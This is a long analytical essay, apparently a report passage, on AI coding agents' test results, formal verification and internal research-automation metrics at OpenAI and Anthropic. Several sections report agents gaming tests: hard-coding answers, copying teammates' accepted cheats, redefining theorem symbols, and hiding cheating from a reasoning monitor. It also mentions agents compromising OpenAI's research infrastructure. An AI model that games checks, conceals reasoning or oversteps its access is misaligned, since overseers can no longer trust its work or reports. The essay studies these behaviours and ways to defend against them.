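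The models are also old. The earliest came out in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, more than a year ago. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions seemed to widen over that period, but the trend isn't statistically significant when METR includes only the models that led the field at release. The study therefore can't show whether current models have closed the gap. It does show that a benchmark score of 60% didn't mean maintainers would have merged 60% of the solutions.

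### Tests that no correct program can pass

It's often hard to tell whether an agent has gamed a test or misunderstood the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes most of this doubt by making the tests contradict the specification. In the leap-year example, the specification would state the correct rule, but a test would require the answer "yes" for 2023. A correct function would fail that test, so an agent that passes all the tests has almost certainly cheated. The leading models of 2025 cheated frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often.

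The benchmark shows what agents do when honest work can't succeed, so it doesn't measure how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, where solving the problem may be easier than evading the test. But agents also encounter faulty tests outside such experiments. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that open-source developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which reports scores on that benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

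*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used ImpossibleBench problems to study whether agents learn to cheat from one another. When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the 84 cases where it could see a teammate's successful cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84. A model's strength alone therefore doesn't predict whether it will cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat more may depend on the set-up.

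### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that used six commercial models, and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. About 80% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the findings are about that model.

Every agent received a problem with one faulty test. It was instructed not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The harness automatically labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and correct code was labelled "rejected".

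In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among single agents who received that sentence and fell to 4 of 68 among team members who worked without it. The sentence only described how the harness worked, but many agents apparently treated it as permission to cheat.

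Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Only 4% did so when the record contained nothing but honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. A third of agents had cheated before seeing any teammate's work, so a team with no cheaters was probably working on a problem that made cheating harder or less tempting. A later experiment avoids this difficulty by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

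| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Even so, one accepted cheat more than doubled the rate for Luna and raised it almost tenfold for GPT-4.1.

Vaid suggests that agents may take the label as permission to cheat, or may copy the cheat because it is the only working example in the record of how to pass. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Removing the labels reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, which suggests that the example itself matters. But when single agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 of 60.

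Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 33% of those with an empty record, so it's hard to say how much the rejected example contributed.

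To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code, and one agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads also depends heavily on the task.

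Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

A context reset also seems to help. When the work stayed in one long conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A reset would not remove cheats already in the repository, though.

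### Protecting the tests

Every agent in Vaid's experiments had clear instructions not to cheat, so instructions alone don't solve the problem. Developers can also restrict what the agent can change or see, or have something other than the tests judge its work. The leap-year function shows how much these measures differ:

| Check | Divides by 4 only | Duplicate function | List of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
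| Test file that the agent can't edit | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hidden test for 1900 | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Hidden test for 2028 | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Property test: 97 leap years in 400 | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| Reviewer who reads the code | Probably caught | Caught if the reviewer knows the project | Caught |

Making the test file read-only prevents an agent from deleting a test or changing the required answer. This is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, and Anthropic's web-app builder had only a strongly worded instruction against such edits. But the agent can still read the tests and hard-code the answers they require.

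Hidden tests address this by keeping some of the answers from the agent. They have to cover varied cases, since the list of two years happens to give the right answer for 1900. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't test this. Hidden tests also can't correct a mistaken requirement. If they include the same wrong answer for 2023, a correct function will fail.

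Hiding tests can also make it harder for agents to fix their mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired more of their mistakes when they learned which test had failed, but revealing this gives away part of the hidden test. Developers can keep two sets of tests, one that the agent may run as often as it likes and another that they use to decide whether the work is finished. If the agent has to make repairs many times after failing the final set, that set gradually becomes visible too.

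A separate evaluator can read the code and notice a list of two years or a needless duplicate. Vaid's reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, which is strong evidence that a model can recognise blatant faults but weaker evidence that it can recognise subtle ones. An evaluator agent may also be too lenient until someone tunes it, as Rajasekaran's was. Using an evaluator's verdicts to train the model risks teaching it to hide its cheating. Vaid cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

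### From tests to proofs

Even a large test suite tries only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a stated property for every input that the statement covers. For the leap-year function, the property would be

$$\forall y:\ \text{leap}(y) \iff 4 \mid y \ \text{ and } \ (100 \nmid y \ \text{ or } \ 400 \mid y)$$

Here $4 \mid y$ means 4 divides $y$ exactly, and $100 \nmid y$ means 100 doesn't. Neither the divide-by-4 function nor the list of two years has this property, so no valid proof exists for either.

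A language model is well suited to writing such proofs because its mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so an agent has almost no chance of getting a false proof past it. A test suite doesn't offer this protection, because incorrect code can still pass the tests.

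Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with a joint project with the company Theorem, in which Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of programs built from 123 open-source libraries.

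The project began with fuzz tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already runs. These tests feed a library enormous numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned them into statements to prove. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each statement concerns one entry point, the place where a fuzz test passes its input to the library. The statement is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzz testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them.

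The proofs are about the compiled program, which consists of RISC-V instructions. A proof about the source code alone would not rule out errors introduced by the compiler, and Claude's C compiler sometimes introduced such errors.

The proofs are far too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines. But once the checker has accepted a proof, people need to review only the checker, the statement and the assumptions.

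A program that can crash can't be proved crash-free, so when Claude found a bug, it had to repair the library before it could finish the proof. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug, in the library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory reserved for them, a kind of fault that attackers often exploit. Where Claude changed the code, the proof covers the repaired version, so users benefit only after the maintainers adopt the repair. Claude failed to prove some of the specifications, which Anthropic is also publishing.

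The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years gives a sense of how the labor required has changed, but the two projects proved very different things. The seL4 proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires, and they also cover security. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, finished proving that the version for AArch64 processors prevents one application from learning another's information without permission. The statements proved about the 123 libraries are mostly that a program won't crash, which would be true of all three versions of the leap-year function, including the list of two years. According to OpenNET, the same project obtained a stronger result for at least one program by proving that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method follows its published standard.

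Proving that code does the right thing was still much harder than passing tests for the models of early 2026. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* compares the two on the same 20 tasks, using successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to Claude Opus 4.7. The models' success rate was at least 75 percentage points higher on the tests than on the proofs. A model can write a correct function and fail to prove it, so a missing proof doesn't mean the code was wrong. But with so few proofs completed, they couldn't yet replace tests as the everyday check on an agent's work.

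### Why a proof still needs the right specification

Suppose the person who writes the leap-year specification forgets the century rule and asks for a proof of

$$\forall y:\ \text{leap}(y) \iff 4 \mid y$$

The divide-by-4 function has this property for every year. An agent can prove it and the checker will correctly accept the proof, but the function will still give the wrong answer for 1900.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that this has become the main difficulty as proofs become easier to produce. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 model part of Anthropic's own software in the proof language Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proofs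 are about a model that may leave out something the real program does. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in stressing the need for expertise, but the leap-year example shows that their logical point is sound.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume that the program runs in a single thread, that it has a fixed amount of memory and that Linux behaves according to a particular model. If an application calls the same library from several threads at once, the proof doesn't apply. Even seL4's proofs rest on a published list of assumptions, and Proofcraft has to extend the proofs to each type of processor separately.

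If the agent writes the specification, the problems that the proof was meant to solve return. The agents on SpecGuardBench often wrote faulty checks from a written specification, and an agent could make the same mistakes in a formal one. An agent may also weaken the statement to be proved. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that made a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, a trick that the checker accepted and that spread through their shared library. The specification therefore needs the same protection as a test file, and a person has to read it.

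Checking the specification is a much smaller job than reading the code or the proof. The whole leap-year rule, for example, fits on one line. But a person can approve a specification only if they know what the software should do. In the earlier timer example, an agent could prove that the function always returns a bare number unchanged, and the timer would still go off almost at once.

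## Agents in OpenAI's research organisation

Much of the work in AI research has no test suite or specification that defines a correct answer in advance. A researcher may ask an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down, or which of two ideas deserves a larger experiment. OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use agents for such work: *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

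Both reports track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to publish such measurements. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the averages cover many people who don't come up with research ideas.

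### The research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company now considers the goal met. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

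The definition of an intern doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may get, so a system that completes one in ten three-day tasks while a researcher corrects it would arguably qualify. OpenAI's figures for tasks of four to eight hours are more informative, though they cover at most a day's work.

### How OpenAI judges success

The tasks are requests that researchers made to coding agents in their daily work. A classifier, itself an AI agent, looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI also records whether a person had to intervene, and groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

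OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The omissions probably aren't random, because it's easy to see whether an agent has fixed a crash, but a proposal for a better training method may take months to prove right or wrong. In the September report, OpenAI also left out points on its charts that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

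A classifier can rate work too highly, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did before he tuned it. If it does so equally every month, the success rates are too high but their trend is still informative. If newer models write more convincing accounts of failed work, however, the trend is wrong too. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their success rates don't form a single series.

### Spending and running time

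OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the list prices that outside customers pay. In early 2026 the median researcher used very little. Willison describes a chart on which the daily value rises to about $50 by April, stays around $150 to $165 from June into July, and then climbs steeply to $600. The later figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and its growth rates give the values for September:

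| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

The median rose fourfold in about two months. This agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which fitted a curve to the data and allowed its growth rate to change over time. At $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year would use $600,000 worth of computation at list prices, although OpenAI presumably pays less to provide it.

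A higher value doesn't necessarily mean more work. OpenAI says researchers may have switched to more expensive models, and that changes to models and harnesses also affect the total. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, but use was already growing quickly before then. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the research department's median output in tokens, which doesn't depend on price, was 56 times higher in June than in November 2025. The engineering department's rose 27-fold.

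The reports also give agents' running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every workday of human labour. By the November report, the daily average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

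These two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first divides the agents' running time by the days people worked, while the second averages it over researchers and days. If the second includes weekends, when agents can run but few people work, 5.7 a day is equivalent to about 8 per human workday ($5.7 \times 7/5$). If it covers only working days and everyone in the organisation, the two measures are almost the same. An elevenfold rise to 5.7 implies a starting point of about 0.5, which fits the September report's account of the months before June. Running time therefore almost certainly grew after August, but the 84% increase calculated from the two figures is unreliable.

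An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. One request can account for several of these agents, because the September report's counts include subagents that other agents started.

In the August figure, an agent that spends eight hours on a failed repair counts as much as one that spends eight hours on a successful repair. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) is therefore wrong to describe the figure as "more than three days of research output" for each human day.

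### Six phases of AI research

To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output with a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases. Suppose a team wants to know whether removing faulty programs from the training data makes a model better at coding:

| Phase | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Give this question computing time ahead of others |
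| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan two training runs that differ only in their data |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write a filter that finds the faulty programs |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Start both runs and watch for problems |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out whether the difference in scores could be chance |
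| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Tell other teams whether to use the filter |

In January, agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. Every category of work had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the tokens agents produced.

One reason is that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. But planning would make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision to drop an experiment might take 200 tokens to explain, while 2,000 lines of code take about 24,000, at a dozen tokens a line. The decision would account for less than 1% of the total. OpenAI's statement is therefore better evidence than the token count that people make these decisions.

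Researchers also ask one another for technical help less often. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the classifier, but it doesn't show how good the agents' answers were.

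### Success without human help

The November report gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without any intervention. The first two rows of the table contain OpenAI's estimates. The other two apply METR's formula for time horizons to them, on the assumption that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
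| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The implied horizons are much less certain, especially at 80%, because estimating them requires extending a curve well beyond the two points that define it.

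The rough calculation helps explain a disagreement about the data. Naam argues that horizons inside OpenAI are falling further behind what benchmarks suggest, because the 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. The calculation also gives slow growth at 80%, but at 50% it gives a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The agents improved on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so how fast progress looks depends largely on which success rate is used.

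At either rate, the horizons are far below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Part of the gap comes from how the measures are defined. METR times people who are new to each task, so its tasks count as longer, and OpenAI's measure leaves out every success that needed a correction. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention, so agents contributed to many more finished tasks than the unassisted rate reflects.

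The 46% also applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. Anthropic has tried to estimate that share for its own work.

### Monitoring runs and writing inference code

Agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and serving (delivering those answers to users).

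An agent that monitors a run checks logs and measurements for problems, such as a sudden rise in the model's error, and reports what it finds. It usually doesn't have to change anything. Inference code has to give the right answers quickly while sharing the work among many chips, and a change that speeds up one part may slow down another or alter the model's output.

The gap may exaggerate the difference in the agents' ability. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, and the monitoring score also depends on how often runs go wrong. If four out of five checks should find nothing, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time but useless. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% as a difficulty with "core software engineering". That is too broad, because inference code is one demanding speciality, and agents elsewhere have written whole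 applications.

The difference between types of work also makes the overall trend harder to interpret. Imagine that researchers delegated only these two types of task, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%:

| Share of tasks that are monitoring | Overall success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 47% |

Here the overall rate rises by more than half although the agents haven't improved. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI, since monitoring was one of the uses that grew most noticeably up to August. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

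But researchers may also give agents harder problems as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. Better models probably explain part of the rise, because scores on fixed benchmarks also improved over these months, but nobody can say how much. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

### What the researchers think

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

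If a team's output were proportional to its size, the first answer would mean that six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without them, a gain of at least two thirds per person. But the choice was hypothetical. Teams that have reorganised their work around agents would also find it disruptive to go without them for three months, which may partly explain the answers. Respondents were less willing to give up computing power than people, which suggests that they considered computing power scarcer.

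In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. For that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Codex's reported role in generating ideas may be the most important change in either report, because it concerns the ideas themselves rather than the code that tests them. It is also among the hardest to verify, since "helped to generate" could mean that Codex proposed an idea or that it ran the analysis in which a person noticed one. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

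### More code, but few extra experiments

The amount of code grew much faster than the number of experiments. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the November charts as showing about an eightfold rise in lines of code changed per contributor. The number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 doubts that lines of code correspond closely to productivity, and Cursor's browser and OpenAI's own app support that doubt.

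The September report found that experiments per active experimenter in August were the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. That is compatible with little growth afterwards. OpenAI notes that the earlier increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly since 2025. More computing power allows more experiments regardless of who writes the code.

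A shortage of computing power could also explain why the number of experiments levelled off while the amount of code kept growing. If a team has enough chips to run ten experiments a week and agents prepare fifty, forty have to wait. Agents might still have made research more productive without raising the number of experiments, by helping researchers design larger ones or avoid pointless ones.

The November report's remaining output measure is a capability index called "OpenAI ECI", named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The goal of the research is better models, and such an index comes closer to measuring that than code or experiments do. But more chips, more staff and better agents can all raise the index, and an idea from October may not affect a released model until months later.

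All these measurements come from OpenAI, which sells coding agents and has announced a date for automating research. It has also published unfavourable results, such as the 25% success rate. Its usage figures cover most but not all of its internal tools, so some of the apparent growth could come from staff moving from uncounted tools to counted ones.

### How safety restrictions moved computation

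On 20 July, according to the reports, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter controls.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Computation for this training fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused the training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning computation on Astra-class models went into testing the new safeguards.

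On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions to Astra itself because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computation allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

These percentages are enough to work out how the total was divided. If Astra-class models had a share $a$ of the computation beforehand, then

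$$0.172\,(1-a) = 0.85 \times 0.592\,a$$

which gives $a \approx 25.5\%$. For every 100 units of computation in the week before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction cut work on Astra by more than half but reduced total work by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to models the new rules didn't cover, and staff described doing so. The figures cover only one week and the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed. They don't show whether the work on other models was as valuable as the Astra work it replaced.

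EconoTimes reports that staff contributions to safety and alignment, which OpenAI estimates in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of the July incident.

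## Anthropic's research work and METR's outside check

Anthropic released similar data about its own staff in an article in June 2026, a post in September, and the registration statement it filed in October before selling shares to the public. From August to October, METR worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's research had sped up.

### Code per engineer

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. According to the October filing, the share was above 90% in September, and the 90% figure is also in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

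The amount of code grew even faster. Each engineer merged about the same number of lines a day from 2021 to 2024, but 8 times as many by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's article on the filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

Combining the two measures gives a rough upper limit on the code that Claude didn't write:

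| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer (2024 = 1) | 8 | 45 |
| Claude's share | 80% (May) | 90% (September) |
| Code not credited to Claude (2024 = 1) | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Engineers who spend their days directing agents surely don't type 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024. Anthropic explains that the code not credited to Claude includes files generated by other software, and that its records miss some of Claude's work. An engineer who typed as much as in 2024 would now account for about 2% of the total. Claude's share therefore has little room left to rise and is a poor measure of further progress.

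A fivefold rise from one quarter to the next also seems too fast to be a rise in useful work. Activity did increase, since Anthropic's daily merges also rose several times over between May and early September. But Anthropic calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold figure would still mean more than twice the output per researcher if the new lines of code are as good as the old ones.

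Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes made the service more reliable for customers, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

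### Open-ended problems and the next step

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

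A session counts as successful if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. The 76% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, and an open-ended task can be short. Both rates can also change when staff delegate different work.

A fixed test avoids that last problem. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times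 as fast. The comparison between models is still good evidence of progress on a task with a clear goal.

Agents have also designed experiments themselves. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, they worked on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Results fall between a floor, the weak model's own score, and a ceiling, the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. The measure is the share of the gap that a method closes:

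$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

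Choosing what to try next is closer to the judgement that Anthropic says Claude still lacks. To test this skill, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

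This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share $d$ of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model then makes the better choice in

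$$0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

of cases. If a fifth of decisions are detours, that comes to 29%. The model would win more than half the time only if detours made up over two thirds of all decisions. But a model doesn't have to be the better researcher to be useful here. If it questioned a researcher's plan just before a detour, it could save hours, provided that it didn't interrupt the good plans as well.

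### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research and development AI performs. Anthropic's own index put the share that Claude "led" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report, describes how the company built the index:

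1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of which are the most specific kind.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. In between, AI first assists people, then collaborates with them, then leads. At AL4, which seems to be the level Anthropic calls leading, the AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

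None of the work was fully autonomous in August. AI at least collaborated in over 90% of it, so people and Claude still shared the job in roughly two thirds of the work. A task counts toward the 26% once it crosses a single threshold on this scale. Many tasks may have been just below that threshold in February, and a modest improvement would then have moved them all across it at once.

The percentage also depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. If all 378 specific categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. An imaginary team with four kinds of work shows how much the choice matters:

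| Kind of work | Tasks a month | Hours of human time | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed tests | 500 | 50 | Claude |
| Watching training runs | 300 | 50 | Claude |
| Analysing experiments | 150 | 300 | A person |
| Choosing experiments | 50 | 100 | A person |

Claude leads half of the categories, 80% of the tasks, and work that takes up 20% of the human hours. None of these figures accounts for how important the work is. A bad choice of experiment, for example, could waste more than all the repaired tests save.

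The share can also rise without Claude taking over anything people used to do. If Claude leads 10 of a team's 100 tasks and then starts 20 new ones that nobody had time for, its share goes from 10% to 25% ($30/120$). The 800 fixes in April were new work that nobody had time for.

Claude gathered and rated the evidence, so Anthropic's staff would need to rate a sample themselves to find out whether Claude's ratings overstate its role. AI also does most of the supervising. According to IT之家, automatic monitors each week selected about 100,000 records of agents' work for a closer look and passed about 50 of them to people. Other monitors blocked about one action in 47,000.

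### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of the researchers, and the median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

To answer, a person has to imagine doing the same work without AI, which may be hard for someone who has used agents every day for a year. They may remember a program that took an hour instead of a day and forget the afternoon they spent finding a mistake in it. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the estimate because a real fourfold gain would imply much faster AI progress overall.

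The best-known evidence against such estimates comes from METR's July 2025 paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by about 20%.

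Developers in METR's trial took 1.19 times as long to finish tasks with AI but thought they had taken 0.8 times as long, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, but there's no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools. The trial shows only that skilled developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them. The slowdown it measured is out of date, because it applies to the models of early 2025.

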